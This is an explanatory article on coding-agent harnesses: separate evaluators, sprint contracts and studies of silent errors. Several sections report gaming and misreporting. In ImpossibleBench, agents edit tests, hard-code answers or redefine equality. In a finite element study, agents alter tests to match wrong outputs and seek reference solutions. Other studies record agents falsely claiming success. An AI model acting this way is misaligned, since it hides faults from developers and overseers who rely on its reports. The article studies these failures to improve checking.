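# Separate evaluators and sprint contracts in agentic coding: how they work and how many errors they catch

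## Coding agents, their harnesses and the idea of a separate checker

A coding agent is a language model that edits files, runs commands and tests, and reports when a programming task is done. A programmer describes the task in ordinary English, and the agent works on it alone for minutes or hours. Agents sometimes report that they have finished when they haven't. An agent that judges its own code tends to approve its own mistakes, so some developers now give the judging to a second agent. *Harness design for long-running application development* (2026), by Prithvi Rajasekaran of Anthropic, describes a further step, in which the two agents agree in writing on what "done" will mean before any code exists. Rajasekaran calls this agreement a sprint contract.

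A language model on its own only produces text. The harness, which some authors call a scaffold, is the software around the model that turns this text into work. It consists of the prompts, the tools, the division of roles, the hand-over of files and the rules for stopping. Thoughtworks' *What is an AI agent harness?* describes the basic cycle. The model picks a tool, such as a file search or a test run. The harness carries out the action and adds the result to the text that the model reads before picking again. The cycle ends when the model writes a closing message instead of another tool call, or when a rule in the harness stops the run. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once (its context window), so on long jobs the harness must also select what to keep and what to drop.

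### One request, from prompt to report

Suppose a developer at an online shop asks a coding agent for a payment endpoint, an address on the shop's server to which the customer's app sends a purchase. The developer also requires that retrying a payment never create a second transaction. Replies can get lost, and if the app receives no reply within ten seconds, it sends the request again, even though the first attempt may have gone through. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (Sion and April, 2026) uses this requirement as an illustration, and the code below is one way an agent could get it wrong.

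The agent searches the project for existing payment code, finds out how the project runs its tests, and writes a handler with five steps:

1. Read the request and its key, a unique label that the app attaches to each purchase and repeats on a retry.
2. Look up the key in the database. If a transaction with that key exists, return its stored result and stop.
3. Otherwise, ask the card company to charge the card.
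4. When the card company answers, save the transaction together with its key.
5. Report success to the app.

Then the agent writes a test that sends a payment, waits for the reply, sends the identical payment again and counts the transactions in the database. The count is one, as it should be. The agent reports that it has added the endpoint, that retries are safe and that all tests pass.

The code is wrong because it can charge a customer twice. If the card company takes twelve seconds to answer on a busy evening, the app gives up after ten and retries. The handler looks up the key and finds nothing, because the original request is still waiting at step 3 and the key isn't saved until step 4. The handler then charges the card again, and both charges go through. Sion and April give the same sequence as their counterexample, in which a payment request times out and is retried, leaving two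 stored transactions. The agent's test could not have exposed the error because it always waited for the first reply before sending the second request. Once the bug is known, the repair is small: the handler should save the key before charging, under a database rule that forbids duplicates.

This is a silent error, meaning a fault in work that the agent has reported as complete and that nothing has flagged. A bug that makes a test fail is not silent, and this one wouldn't have been either if the agent had said in its report that it never tried slow replies. Instead, the developer will probably hear about it from a customer who notices it on a bank statement.

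The developer who ships this endpoint is relying on self-validation, which means accepting work based on checks that the work's author wrote and ran.

### What a passing test establishes

Every test needs an input and a way to tell whether the output is right, which is called the test oracle. Some jobs have a good oracle. For long-running scientific work, Anthropic suggests using a reference implementation, meaning an older program that already gives trusted answers, or a clearly quantifiable objective. *Long-running Agents* (Osmani, 2026) describes how Claude Opus 4.6 spent a few days building a solver for equations used in cosmology and brought its results to within one percent of an established program's. The payment endpoint has no such program to compare against, so its oracle is the agent's own reading of one English sentence.

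The agent's reading of the task can also be wrong. For example, it might ignore keys and take "retry" to mean any second payment from the same card, for the same amount, within a minute. It then writes a handler that merges such payments and a test that checks that two of them produce one transaction. The test passes because it is based on the same misreading as the code, but a customer who buys a coffee and then another for a friend is charged for only one. Sion and April treat this as a separate danger from incomplete testing. More tests from the same author might eventually have included a slow reply, but more tests based on this misreading would also pass.

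The coffee test is also a false oracle, meaning that it rejects correct behaviour. It fails when run against a properly built endpoint, so an evaluator that relied on it would make the generator break working code.

To count silent errors, researchers need a measure that does not rest on the agent's own tests. They use hidden tests, which the generator never sees and which the researchers run on its finished work. For the payment endpoint, a hidden test might replace the card company with a stand-in that answers after twelve seconds. Sion and April turn the idea into a number. Let $T_v$ be the visible tests, available to the agent, and $T_h$ a hidden set derived from the same specification, and let $acc_T(P)$ mean that program $P$ passes every test in $T$. The evaluation gap is then

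$$\Delta_{eval} = \Pr[acc_{T_v}(P)] - \Pr[acc_{T_h}(P)]$$

For example, if an agent's programs pass all the visible tests on 90 of 100 tasks and all the hidden tests on 70, the gap is 20 percentage points. A gap of zero would not prove the programs correct, because hidden tests cannot cover every case either. Sion and April's sample report on the payment requirement leaves one line open, about retries that reach different copies of the server at the same moment. Their imagined test environment does not reproduce that situation.

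Researchers also learn little from hidden tests if the tasks are too easy. Sion and April began with 20 short programming problems from two public collections. They showed the agent the original tests and hid an extended set. The agent solved 19 of the problems. One failure was not enough to compare ways of checking, so their main study used 46 seeded faults in three services that, like the payment endpoint, must keep track of earlier requests. A seeded fault is a bug that researchers insert deliberately to see which checks detect it. This method provides plenty of errors to find, but they may not resemble the errors an agent makes on its own.

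### Where the separation of author and checker comes from

Software engineers distrusted programmers checking their own work long before language models wrote code. Sion and April start from an old maxim of testing practice, that programmers should not test their own programs. The payment example shows why, since whoever forgot about slow replies while writing the handler will most likely forget them again while writing the test.

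Developers of critical software made the maxim an organisational rule, called independent verification and validation. People outside the development team check that a product meets its specification and serves its purpose. The engineering standard IEEE 1012 distinguishes technical, managerial and financial independence, which roughly mean that the checkers form their own view of the problem, do not report to the developers' manager and do not depend on the developers' budget. Sion and April also cite the aviation standard DO-178C, which requires more verification, done more independently, as the software becomes more critical. But separation has a known limit. In an experiment that Sion and April cite, Knight and Leveson found that program versions written independently of one another still failed in correlated ways.

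Language-model researchers adopted the division of labour early. AgentCoder (2023) had one agent design tests and another write code. CodeT, from the same period, ranked candidate programs by how well they agreed with model-generated tests. Sion and April point out that both systems used the tests to get better code. Neither was built to decide whether that code was fit for release.

By 2025 agents were working for hours, and stopping too early had become a problem. Osmani writes that models, when asked whether they are finished, say yes more often than they should. Geoffrey Huntley's "Ralph Wiggum" technique, which appeared in July 2025, addressed this with a script that gives the agent a prompt, lets it do one task from a list, and starts it again. *How to Build Agents That Run for Hours Without Losing the Plot* (Prabaker and Wilson, 2026) describes a plugin for Claude Code, a widely used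 coding agent, that instead intercepts the agent's attempt to stop and sends it back to the task until it gives an agreed signal of completion or reaches a maximum number of rounds. These loops keep an agent working, but they help little with the payment endpoint, where the agent's own test passes every time it runs.

### The harness of November 2025

The sprint contract developed directly from a design in Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (2025). The task was to build a whole web application from a line such as "build a clone of claude.ai". A job that size doesn't fit in one context window, so it takes many sessions, and each starts with no memory of the one before. Anthropic found that even Claude Opus 4.5, then a frontier model, failed in two ways. Sometimes the agent tried to build the entire application at once and ran out of context halfway through, so in the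 next session it had to guess what the half-built parts were for. Later in a project, an agent starting a new session would see that much of the application already existed and declare the job done.

The remedy had two roles. The first was an initializer agent, which ran once at the start. It wrote a start-up script, a progress log and a list of features, and recorded the first version of the project in git, the usual tool for tracking changes to code. The feature list defined what counted as done, so agents didn't have to rely on memory for it. For the claude.ai clone, the list had more than 200 features. Each entry had a short description, the steps for checking the feature in the running application, and a field for whether it passed, which the initializer set to false for every feature.

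A coding agent did the rest. Prabaker and Wilson of Anthropic describe its routine. In each session, the agent read the progress log, started the application and checked that it still ran. It then picked one feature that did not yet pass, built it and tried it out in a browser. If the feature worked, the agent saved the code and marked the feature as passing in the list, and a new session took the next one. The team kept the list in JSON, a rigid data format, because its models were less likely to overwrite JSON than ordinary prose. The team also told the agent in its prompt that "it is unacceptable to remove or edit tests", which suggests that agents had been doing so.

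*Long-Running Agent Harness for Multi-Context Software Development* (2025), a summary of the design by the software vendor ZenML, reports that Claude tended to mark features complete after testing pieces of the code, without noticing that the features failed for a user. Anthropic had Claude try features out in a browser to correct this, which helped a great deal. However, the browser tool could not display the browser's own pop-up alerts, and features that relied on them stayed buggier than the rest. ZenML also notes that Anthropic published no success rates for the harness, so the reported improvement is Anthropic's impression of its own product.

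The harness separated writing the criteria from judging the work, which self-validation combines. The initializer wrote the criteria before any code existed, but the coding agent still gave the verdict. If the payment endpoint were on the feature list, its entry might say to pay, wait for confirmation, send the same payment again and check that there is one transaction. The session that wrote the faulty handler would follow these steps, find one transaction and set the field to true. Nobody in the process was responsible for objecting that the steps were too weak. The list could also be wrong in other ways, and Wilson says that its hundreds of features, fixed in advance, sometimes forced later sessions to carry out mistaken design decisions.

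Anthropic left open whether one general agent or several specialised ones, including one for testing, would do better. In the March 2026 post, Rajasekaran used three specialised agents: a planner, which expands a short request into a product specification; a generator, which writes the code; and a separate evaluator, which judges the generator's work. Others call the evaluator a verifier, tester or reviewer, and Sion and April call the generator a builder. Before coding starts on a chunk of work, the generator and evaluator agree in writing on what it will deliver and how they will test it. This agreement is called a sprint contract.

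VentureBeat reports that Claude Code now gives users a built-in evaluator, separate from the working agent, that decides whether a goal has been met. The documentation advises users to state a check, such as the project's test command finishing without an error. The faulty payment endpoint would pass that check, so a system with a separate evaluator can still accept faulty work. A few more terms help describe how an evaluator can fail and how separate it is from the generator.

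| Term | Meaning | With the payment endpoint |
| --- | --- | --- |
| False acceptance | The evaluator approves code that is wrong | It reruns the generator's test, counts one transaction and approves |
| False rejection | The evaluator refuses code that is correct | It insists that two separate coffees should make one transaction |
| Context independence | The evaluator starts from a fresh conversation, without the generator's reasoning or tests | It gets the developer's request and the running endpoint, and has to think of its own tests |
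| Model independence | The evaluator runs on a different model from the generator | One company's model writes the handler and another company's model checks it |

A separate checker won't necessarily catch what the generator misses. The evaluator is also a language model, and Anthropic found that it tended to grade model-written work generously until Rajasekaran had tuned its prompt over several rounds.

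An alternative to adding a checker, even one that catches errors, is to wait for a better model that makes fewer of them. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* argues that a harness encodes assumptions about what the model cannot do alone, and that these assumptions go out of date. The company's engineers had built one harness to handle Claude Sonnet 4.5's tendency to wrap up early as its context window filled. Opus 4.5 largely stopped doing this, so that part of the harness became unnecessary. Wang (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, found something similar for planning, which raised accuracy in weaker models but mostly saved money in stronger ones. Wang did not vary evaluators, so the study leaves open whether a separate checker removes more silent errors than the next model would, and at what cost. If the next model saves the key before it charges the card,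 an evaluator that spends an hour testing slow replies adds to the cost of this endpoint without improving it.

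## Why a coding agent misses its own errors

The payment endpoint went wrong once because the agent never tried a slow reply, and once because the agent misread "retry" and based its test on the same misreading. Sion and April add that self-validation can also fail when the agent works towards passing the tests and loses sight of the specification. A second checker helps with some of these failures but can easily repeat others.

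### Three ways for a passing test to mislead

In a self-validation loop, the agent reads the specification $S$ and forms its own interpretation of it, $\hat{S}$. It writes a program and a set of tests based on $\hat{S}$, and keeps revising until the program passes those tests and any visible tests that came with the task. Then it reports that the job is done.

The loop ends when the tests pass, so the tests act as a reward. But a visible test suite covers only a small part of the possible inputs. If it checks a function on five inputs, any program that gives the right answers on those five will pass, including one that looks them up in a table. Far more programs pass the tests than satisfy $S$, and the loop gives the agent no extra reward for writing one that also satisfies $S$.

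A misreading, where $\hat{S}$ differs from $S$, can do damage without any such incentive, as with the two coffees. Sion and April call this a common-mode failure, in which one wrong belief shapes both the code and the tests, so both are wrong on the same inputs.

Incomplete tests are a problem even when the agent reads the specification correctly and writes a correct program. One service in Sion and April's study handles documents and payments. Its specification ties each payment's key to the user, not the login session, so a customer who logs in again and retries still pays only once. Claude Sonnet 5.5, the generator, built this correctly in every run but never tested it. When the researchers inserted a fault that tied the key to the session, all of the generator's tests still passed, so they would not have caught a later change that introduced the same fault.

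Sion and April observed only this one of the three failures. The evaluation gap between visible and hidden tests was zero in all 15 runs of their main study. The one program that failed in their pilot produced a gap of 10 percentage points on its collection. It failed hidden tests on a negative input, but the specification didn't settle how to treat negative inputs, so even this gap wasn't clearly the agent's fault. They suspect that a strong generator and precise specifications suppressed the other two failures. Their services were also small. To see agents chase tests or repeat a misreading in them, researchers need tasks on which agents fail.

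### When the tests become the target

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measured test-chasing by altering tests to contradict the specification. The tasks came from two public collections, LiveCodeBench (short, self-contained problems) and SWE-bench (bugs in real projects). For example, a test for a function that should recognise prime numbers might require it to classify 7 as not prime. The instructions told the agent to put the specification first. An agent that follows them must fail the altered tests, so every pass counts as cheating.

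When the researchers changed a single expected value in the tests, GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks but only 2.9% of the LiveCodeBench tasks. Some agents edited the tests despite an explicit ban. Others wrote code that checked for the test's input and returned the expected answer. Agents also counted calls to a function so that it could return different outputs for the same input, or redefined equality so that any comparison would succeed.

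How often agents cheated depended heavily on the set-up. On LiveCodeBench tasks with two contradictory tests, a stricter prompt cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 92% to 1%, but o3 still cheated in 33% of cases. On SWE-bench, letting agents submit repeatedly and see which tests failed raised the honest pass rate from 80% to 83%, but it also raised cheating on the impossible versions from 33% to 38%. Hiding the tests brought cheating close to zero, but the agents then solved fewer of the original tasks. Making the tests read-only avoided that loss but only prevented cheating by editing them. Zhong and colleagues also gave agents a phrase they could use to hand the task to a human. This cut GPT-5's cheating on the SWE-bench tasks with contradictory tests from 54% to 9%, but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

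These models are more than a year old and the tasks could not be passed honestly, so the rates don't show how often a current agent cheats on tests in ordinary work. Sion and April cite SpecBench, a later benchmark with solvable tasks. On its large systems tasks, frontier agents passed nearly all the visible tests but failed hidden tests that combined several features. Most worryingly, some of the programs contained memorised test inputs. The gap between visible and hidden results grew with the size of the code, which may partly explain why three small services showed no gap.

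### What the agents' own checks left out

*Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune, 2026) provides a more direct record of what agents check before they submit. The study gave six models 17 tasks in finite element analysis, a method for computing how a structure bends or vibrates by dividing it into small elements. The agents could run code, write tests and revise. Of 1,020 runs, 249 ended with a submission that failed the researchers' independent checks, and another 94 ended without a submission.

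The researchers drafted a list of failure categories after reading more than 20 failed runs, then refined it with trial judgments from language models. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 each labelled all 249 failures, and a run could receive several labels. The three models gave identical sets of labels in 104 cases, and GPT-6 Astra decided the other 145. People helped to write the categories but didn't assign the final labels, so the shares are best read as approximate.

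| Weakness in the agent's checking | Share of the 249 failures | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inadequate coverage | 73.1% | GPT-5.6 Sol tested a solver for moving 3D structures only on a perfect cube. The solver failed on a distorted mesh. |
| Generic checks | 70.3% | GLM-5.2 checked general properties, such as the symmetry of a matrix, and took them as proof that its solver was right. It also failed on a distorted mesh. |
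| Error shared by code and tests | 28.5% | Kimi K3 misinterpreted a material parameter and calculated the expected results from the same misinterpretation. Four of five independent checks failed. |
| Test changed to fit the code | 12.0% | Kimi K3 replaced a correct expected stress with a calculation that matched its own wrong output. Three of five independent checks failed. |
| Code changed after testing | 6.0% | GPT-5.6 Luna altered a formula after its tests had passed and submitted the untested version, which produced impossible negative values. |
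| Ineffective assertions | 4.4% | GPT-5.6 Luna allowed an error larger than the displacement it was measuring, so an answer of zero would have passed. |

Inadequate coverage and generic checks appeared together in 55% of the failures. In these runs the agent tried only a few cases and judged the results by properties that wrong results can also have. For example, a correct stiffness matrix is symmetric, but many incorrect ones are too.

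Hamdi and colleagues found both kinds of failure that were absent from Sion and April's study. More than a quarter of the failed runs had an error common to the code and the tests, and in about 12% the agent adjusted a test, or its reading of the result, to excuse a discrepancy. That 12% is more relevant to present-day work than any figure in *ImpossibleBench*, because these tasks had correct solutions and the tests were the agents' own. In preliminary runs, some agents also tried to find the reference solutions outside their workspace, so the researchers isolated one of the two harnesses from those files.

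The shares describe failed runs only. Nobody labelled the successful ones, so agents that got the right answer may have tested just as narrowly.

Being good at writing code also doesn't make a model good at checking it. In a separate experiment where models couldn't run code, Claude Fable 5.1 wrote correct programs most often of the 15 models tested, in 87.1% of trials. But only 49.9% of the tests it wrote accepted a correct program and rejected the faulty ones that the researchers had prepared. GPT-6 Astra wrote correct programs slightly less often, in 82.4% of trials, but 82.6% of its tests met the same standard. The faulty programs were not the models' own, so this is indirect evidence about how well models check their own code.

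### False reports of success

Weak checks would do less harm if agents reported their doubts. Rajasekaran observed at Anthropic that agents praise their own work even when it is mediocre. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) counted only how often an agent claims to have completed a task when the records show that it hasn't. For example, an airline agent might tell a customer that a refund has gone through when the database contains none.

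Most of the data come from tau2-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks. Agents built on eight models failed in 1,730 of 9,876 runs. Of the failed runs, 45% in the airline tasks and 47% in the retail tasks ended with a false claim of success. Across all runs, Advani found 616 false successes, or about 6%.

In the telecom tasks the share was only 3%, possibly because the simulated customer could check the state of the system independently. But telecom tasks differ from airline tasks in other ways too, and Advani says more environments of this type are needed to establish the cause.

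The figure for coding agents is higher, but it is older and comes from GPT-4-generation models. In AppWorld, where agents write code to operate email, payment and shopping apps, 75.8% of the failed runs analyzed ended with an explicit report of success. Advani excluded agents that always report success and runs that ended without any report, so the percentage applies only to agents that sometimes report failure. It can't be assumed to hold for current models, though the next experiment shows that they still submit wrong work as complete.

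### What happens when the next request builds on a mistake

Developers rarely ask for just one change. Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, tested ten coding agents on sequences of requests. They built 280 chains of 20 requests each from the histories of 140 open-source Python projects. Each request corresponds to a change that the project's developers made and wrote tests for. Language models turned those tests into written specifications, and the agent saw only the specifications.

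Each request starts a new conversation, but the project keeps the agent's changes from earlier requests. The agent edits the code, runs whatever tests it likes, and submits when it believes the work is complete. A separate grader then runs the hidden tests for this request and the earlier ones. The agent never learns the result, and the next request follows whether or not the tests passed. Cuadron and Gupta call it a silent miss when a submission fails the hidden tests for its own request, and a regression when it breaks a test that passed before.

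The study produces several completion rates, and they measure different things:

| Average or range across agents | What it counts |
| --- | --- |
| About 95% | Single requests, on code that has already passed its checks |
| 66–84% | Requests inside chains, on whatever the agent left behind |
| 51% | Chains in which the final project passes every hidden test |
| 39% | Chains with no silent miss and no regression at any point |

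Most of the drop from 95% to 66–84% inside chains seems to come from earlier failures that persist, rather than from agents making several times as many mistakes. Something new failed at 8.6% of the 55,545 graded requests. At another 18.3%, nothing new failed, but an earlier failure was still there. Together these come to 27%, close to the average shortfall.

The 39% follows from simple compounding. Suppose an agent has a 95.5% chance of handling a request without a miss or a regression, as long as everything before it was right. The chance of getting through 20 requests is then

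$$0.955^{20} \approx 0.40$$

Cuadron and Gupta did this calculation with each agent's own failure rate, and the result was always within 3 percentage points of what they observed. The risk of failure at each request stayed roughly constant as the project grew. A rate of 3 to 6% per request was enough to make most chains fail.

The 51% counts only the final state of the project, so it includes chains that went wrong and later recovered, and compounding therefore doesn't explain it. Recovery was uncommon. Of the 1,697 chains that broke at some point in the agents' first attempts, 360 passed every test by the end. Only 27% of the individual tests that failed along the way ever passed again.

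A mistake that stays in the code also makes the next request harder. When five of the models continued working after a single silent miss, their failure rate on the next request rose by an average of 18 percentage points. Some of that increase could occur because hard requests may cluster in a project's history. To account for this, Cuadron and Gupta had three of the models attempt the same requests starting from the developers' correct code. The models then failed 6 to 14% of the time, compared with 22 to 29% after a miss. The mistake accounted for 9 to 19 percentage points of the failure rate, although the uncertainty range for Claude Fable 5, which had the smallest difference, includes zero.

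Agents could build on agent-written code that had passed the hidden tests almost as well as on human code, with an average loss of about 1 percentage point, so the quality of that code wasn't the problem. They also recovered some of the lost chains after receiving a single outside message that a check had failed.

### Why the agents did not notice

The agents in this experiment ran tests before 97% of submissions, but a pass gave almost no information about whether the submission met its request. Submissions that followed a passing run missed their request 8.3% of the time, compared with 8.6% for all submissions. If the agent's own tests count as the visible ones, the evaluation gap for these submissions is 8.3 points (100% minus 91.7%).

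Cuadron and Gupta also compared 300 silent misses with 300 accepted submissions, from an earlier version of the experiment with five models. The last test run before submission had passed in 78% of the misses and 73% of the accepted submissions, so the two groups look much the same on this measure. The finite element study has no such comparison with successful work. At least 43 of the 300 misses were visible in the agent's own test output, which had named a test that the grader later failed. That test was still failing when the agent last mentioned it.

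One traced case, from a library for building command-line programs called cleo, shows how a mistake can look reasonable to the agent that makes it. Request 8 asked for three decorators, which are short labels that a programmer places above a function to turn it into a command. It specified that two of them must also work when used alone, and GPT-5.6 built this correctly. Request 9 asked for a way to stack the decorators on one function and did not mention single use.

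GPT-5.6 now had a fresh conversation and no memory of request 8. Before editing, it searched the project's history for existing behaviour it should preserve. It found that the decorators had been added in the latest commit and concluded, "There was no earlier decorator contract to preserve". GPT-5.6 had made that commit itself. It rewrote the decorators, tested the stacked form, saw all 41 visible application tests pass and submitted. The hidden test for request 9 passed, but two from request 8 failed from then until the end of the chain.

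In 38.5% of the first failures in a chain, the agent fulfilled the new request completely but broke earlier behaviour, which it had usually built itself.

Some of the recorded failures are not the agents' fault, because developers' tests can be stricter than the specification a model derives from them. Language models labelled the 4,787 failed requests and, after re-running the doubtful ones, attributed 795 (17%) to the tests. No person checked those labels. Nearly all the doubtful requests could be passed, since another agent or attempt had passed them. The true rate of agent error is probably somewhat lower than the headline figures. The comparison between correct and broken starting code should be less affected, because it applies the same tests to both.

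### What a second checker could catch

A second checker is most useful when the tests are incomplete. Another agent, starting from the specification, may think to test the distorted mesh or the customer who logs in again. But it can also miss the same errors as the generator. When two of Cuadron and Gupta's agents both failed somewhere in a chain, they first failed on the same request 45% of the time, compared with about 5% if their failures had been unrelated. Hard requests and strict tests explain some of this overlap. Still, five of the ten models broke the same two tests in the cleo project, so adding another model would not have guaranteed that those errors were caught.

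The cleo case also shows that a checker needs the earlier requirements, or tests that encode them, to catch regressions. A checker given only request 9 would have approved the work. The generator in a fresh conversation has neither the earlier requirements nor the tests.

A shared misreading is harder to remove. A checker that reads the generator's code, explanation or tests may pick up the same wrong interpretation. Even if it sees only the specification, it may read an ambiguous sentence the same way, particularly if it runs on the same model. It can also adopt the generator's unjustified confidence. Advani found that model judges treated an agent's confident closing message as evidence that the task was complete. In Cuadron and Gupta's review experiment, agents judging finished code did barely better than chance.

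A separate checker can keep its tests where the generator can't read or edit them, which rules out most of the tricks in *ImpossibleBench*. This protection weakens if the generator sees the checks while it revises, because passing them then becomes its target.

Catching some failures doesn't require a second model. Of the 15 finite element runs in which the agent changed its code after testing, 14 used a harness that checked only whether the last execution had ended without an error. Automatically rerunning the tests on the exact version submitted would ensure that the final code had been tested.

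No checker that works from the specification can catch a requirement the specification omits. Suppose the shop's owner also wanted refunds to be safe to retry, but the developer never wrote that down. Even if the generator and the evaluator both followed the specification, a customer could receive the same refund twice. Sion and April call this the requirement gap and leave it to a human, who has to approve the criteria before the agent starts to build.

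## The planner, generator and evaluator loop, step by step

In the harness that Prithvi Rajasekaran published at Anthropic on 24 March 2026, the user writes a request of one to four sentences, and no human has to approve anything after that. Agents write the specification, agree on the criteria, build the application and decide when it is finished. If the user forgets a requirement, such as safe refunds, an agent has to think of it. The harness grew out of a simpler two-agent loop that Rajasekaran built to make Claude's web pages look better.

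### The front-end experiment

Claude's pages usually worked but looked generic, and no software test can tell whether a page is well designed. Rajasekaran therefore wrote down what he meant by good design, as four criteria, and gave them to both the generator and the evaluator:

- Design quality: do the colours, type, layout and images form a coherent whole with its own mood?
- Originality: does the page show deliberate choices, or does it rely on templates and stock components? Purple gradients over white cards counted as a fail.
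- Craft: are the spacing, contrast, colour harmony and hierarchy of type technically sound?
- Functionality: can a user find the main actions and complete tasks without guessing?

Rajasekaran weighted design quality and originality more heavily than craft and functionality, because Claude already did well on those. He also gave the evaluator examples with detailed scores, so that its judgments would match his taste and drift less between rounds.

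The generator wrote a page, and the evaluator opened it in a browser through Playwright, a tool that lets a program click, type and take screenshots. The evaluator explored the page, scored it on each criterion and wrote a critique. The generator then refined the design if the scores were going up, or started again in a different style if they weren't. Each page went through 5 to 15 rounds, and a full run could take four hours.

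Rajasekaran took the idea from generative adversarial networks, in which one neural network produces images, another learns to tell them from real ones, and both improve by competing. Prabaker and Wilson point out that the harness borrows only the division of roles. Neither agent is being trained, so the generator can benefit from a critique only by receiving it as text.

According to Anthropic, the scores rose over the rounds and then levelled off, with room for improvement left. Later versions were generally better, but Rajasekaran regularly preferred a middle version to the last one. The pages also tended to become more complicated, as the generator produced more ambitious designs in response to criticism. A loop like this should therefore keep its earlier versions.

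In one run, the generator built a website for a fictional Dutch art museum. After nine rounds it had a polished dark landing page, much as Rajasekaran had expected. In the tenth it discarded that page and built a three-dimensional room with a chequered floor and paintings on the walls, where visitors moved between galleries through doorways. Rajasekaran had not seen Claude do anything like this in a single attempt. He chose the example because it was unusual, so it is weak evidence of what a tenth round typically adds.

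The first drafts, made before the evaluator had given any feedback, were already noticeably better than pages made without any such prompting, so some of the improvement must have come from describing good design in the generator's prompt. The wording of the criteria also had side effects. When they included the phrase "the best designs are museum quality", the pages started to look alike. Rajasekaran gives no scores for the experiment, so readers can't tell how much of the improvement came from the written criteria and how much from the critiques. The same uncertainty applies to the coding harness, because its generator also has the criteria before it starts.

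### From a request to a finished application

For whole applications, Rajasekaran added a planner and divided the work into sprints. In each sprint the generator takes one feature from the specification. Written out as an algorithm, the harness works like this:

```
planner turns the request into a product specification

for each sprint:
    repeat
        generator proposes what to build and how to test it
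        evaluator accepts the proposal or asks for changes
    until they agree                  (the sprint contract)

    repeat
        generator builds or repairs the feature
        generator checks its own work and hands it over
        evaluator tests the running application
        evaluator scores each criterion
        if any score is below its threshold:
            evaluator writes feedback for the generator
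    until every score reaches its threshold
```

Rajasekaran doesn't publish the thresholds, or say how many times a sprint could fail before the harness gave up.

The agents communicate through files. One agent writes a file, and another reads it and replies in the same file or a new one. Prabaker and Wilson add that each agent has its own instructions and context window, and that the harness regularly shows the generator and the evaluator the original specification again. The planner doesn't go back and revise it.

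| Agent | Reads | Writes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Planner | The user's request and a guide to front-end design | The product specification, including a visual style |
| Generator | The specification, the evaluator's replies, the agreed contract and any feedback | Proposals for each contract, and the code, with its history in git |
| Evaluator | The specification, the generator's proposals, the agreed contract and the running application | Replies to the proposals, bug reports, scores and feedback |

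Rajasekaran's main example is a program for making retro video games, and its level editor shows how a request passes through the loop. The user asked for a level editor, among other things, and the planner described a tile-based one for designing game worlds. The contract then set a testable criterion for part of this, that a user should be able to click and drag to fill a rectangle with the selected tile. The generator built the tool, but when the evaluator tested it, tiles appeared only where the drag began and ended. The evaluator marked the criterion as failed and reported that the code contained a function for filling the area, but that releasing the mouse button didn't trigger it properly.

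To test a feature, the evaluator clicks through the application as a user would and checks the server's responses and the contents of the database. It considers the bugs it found when it scores the sprint on product depth, functionality, visual design and code quality. Rajasekaran adapted these criteria from the front-end experiment. Each criterion has a hard threshold, and a score below any threshold fails the sprint. If the evaluator averaged the scores instead, a high score for visual design could let a sprint pass even if the checkout charged customers twice.

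### Why the planner stays vague and the sessions run on

Anthropic instructed its planner to be ambitious about what the product should do but to leave out detailed technical decisions. Rajasekaran worried that a wrong technical detail in the specification would carry over into everything built on it. Suppose a planner for the online shop had written that the server saves a payment's key after charging the card. The double charge would then be part of the specification, and the evaluator might well treat it as correct. He thought it safer to specify what the agents had to deliver and let them work out how as they went. The sprint contract supplies the missing detail one feature at a time.

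The specification for the game maker, which the planner named RetroForge, shows the intended level of detail. In the part Anthropic published, a user wants to duplicate an existing project as a starting point for a new game, and wants a confirmation message before deleting one. The extract lists what a project contains, down to screen resolutions such as 256 by 224 pixels and tiles of 8, 16 or 32 pixels, but doesn't prescribe how the code should store or process any of this.

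A vague planner can still misjudge what the user wants. Rajasekaran had told the planner to look for places to add AI features, so RetroForge got an AI level designer that wasn't in the request. He liked the result, but another user might not have, and an evaluator that compares the application with the specification would have no basis for flagging it.

The design also depended on the model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up work early, even with compaction, which replaces the earlier conversation with a summary so that the same agent can continue. Anthropic therefore used context resets, which clear the context window and start a fresh agent with a hand-over file. The resets solved the problem but made runs slower, more complicated and more expensive. With Opus 4.5, Rajasekaran could drop them and let his agents run continuously through the whole build, relying on compaction.

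In their talk, Prabaker and Wilson date this change one model later, saying that Opus 4.5 still rushed and Opus 4.6 no longer did. The earlier date is probably right, since Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* also gives it.

### The game maker, with and without the harness

Rajasekaran tested the harness with a one-sentence request for a 2D retro game maker with a level editor, a sprite editor (sprites are the small images that make up a game's characters and objects), entity behaviours and a playable test mode. He gave the same sentence to a single agent for comparison. Both set-ups used Opus 4.5, which was Anthropic's best coding model when he began. Anthropic reports these times and costs:

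| | Single agent | Full harness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time | 20 minutes | 6 hours |
| Cost | $9 | $200 |
| Scope | The editors and test mode in the request | 16 features in ten sprints |
| Play mode | Characters appear but don't respond | The user can move a character and play |

The harness took 18 times as long as the single agent and cost 22 times as much. Each sprint cost about $20 on average, more than twice the cost of the single agent's entire application.

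The single agent's application looked fine at first. Then Rajasekaran noticed that fixed panels left much of the screen empty, and that he had to create sprites and entities before filling a level, which the interface didn't explain. The serious problem, a silent error in the application's main function, appeared when he tried to play. Prabaker and Wilson describe a screen with characters, a score and a health display, on which neither the arrow keys nor the space bar did anything. The connection between the entities and the code that runs the game was broken, and nothing on the screen showed where.

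The harness produced a larger and better-looking program. It had animation, sound, ready-made behaviours, AI tools for creating sprites and levels, and links for sharing finished games. Most importantly, play mode worked. But it still had faults:

- After jumping onto a platform, the character overlapped with it.
- An AI-generated level contained a wall too high to jump over, so Rajasekaran got stuck.
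- The interface still didn't explain that sprites and entities had to come first.
- Some layouts and interactions were slightly off, and features deeper in the program had bugs that the evaluator hadn't found because it had not tested them thoroughly.

Rajasekaran blames the missing guidance on the model's limited ability to judge what users need, not on the harness. But the evaluator had access to the running application and could have flagged the problem.

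During the build, the evaluator also found errors that would have been easy to miss. The delete key didn't remove objects from a level, because the code required two variables to be set and clicking an object set only one. A request to reorder the frames of an animation failed because the server checked it against a more general address first and tried to read the word "reorder" as a frame number. Prabaker says this error passed the unit tests, which check small pieces of code separately. It appeared only when the evaluator used the application.

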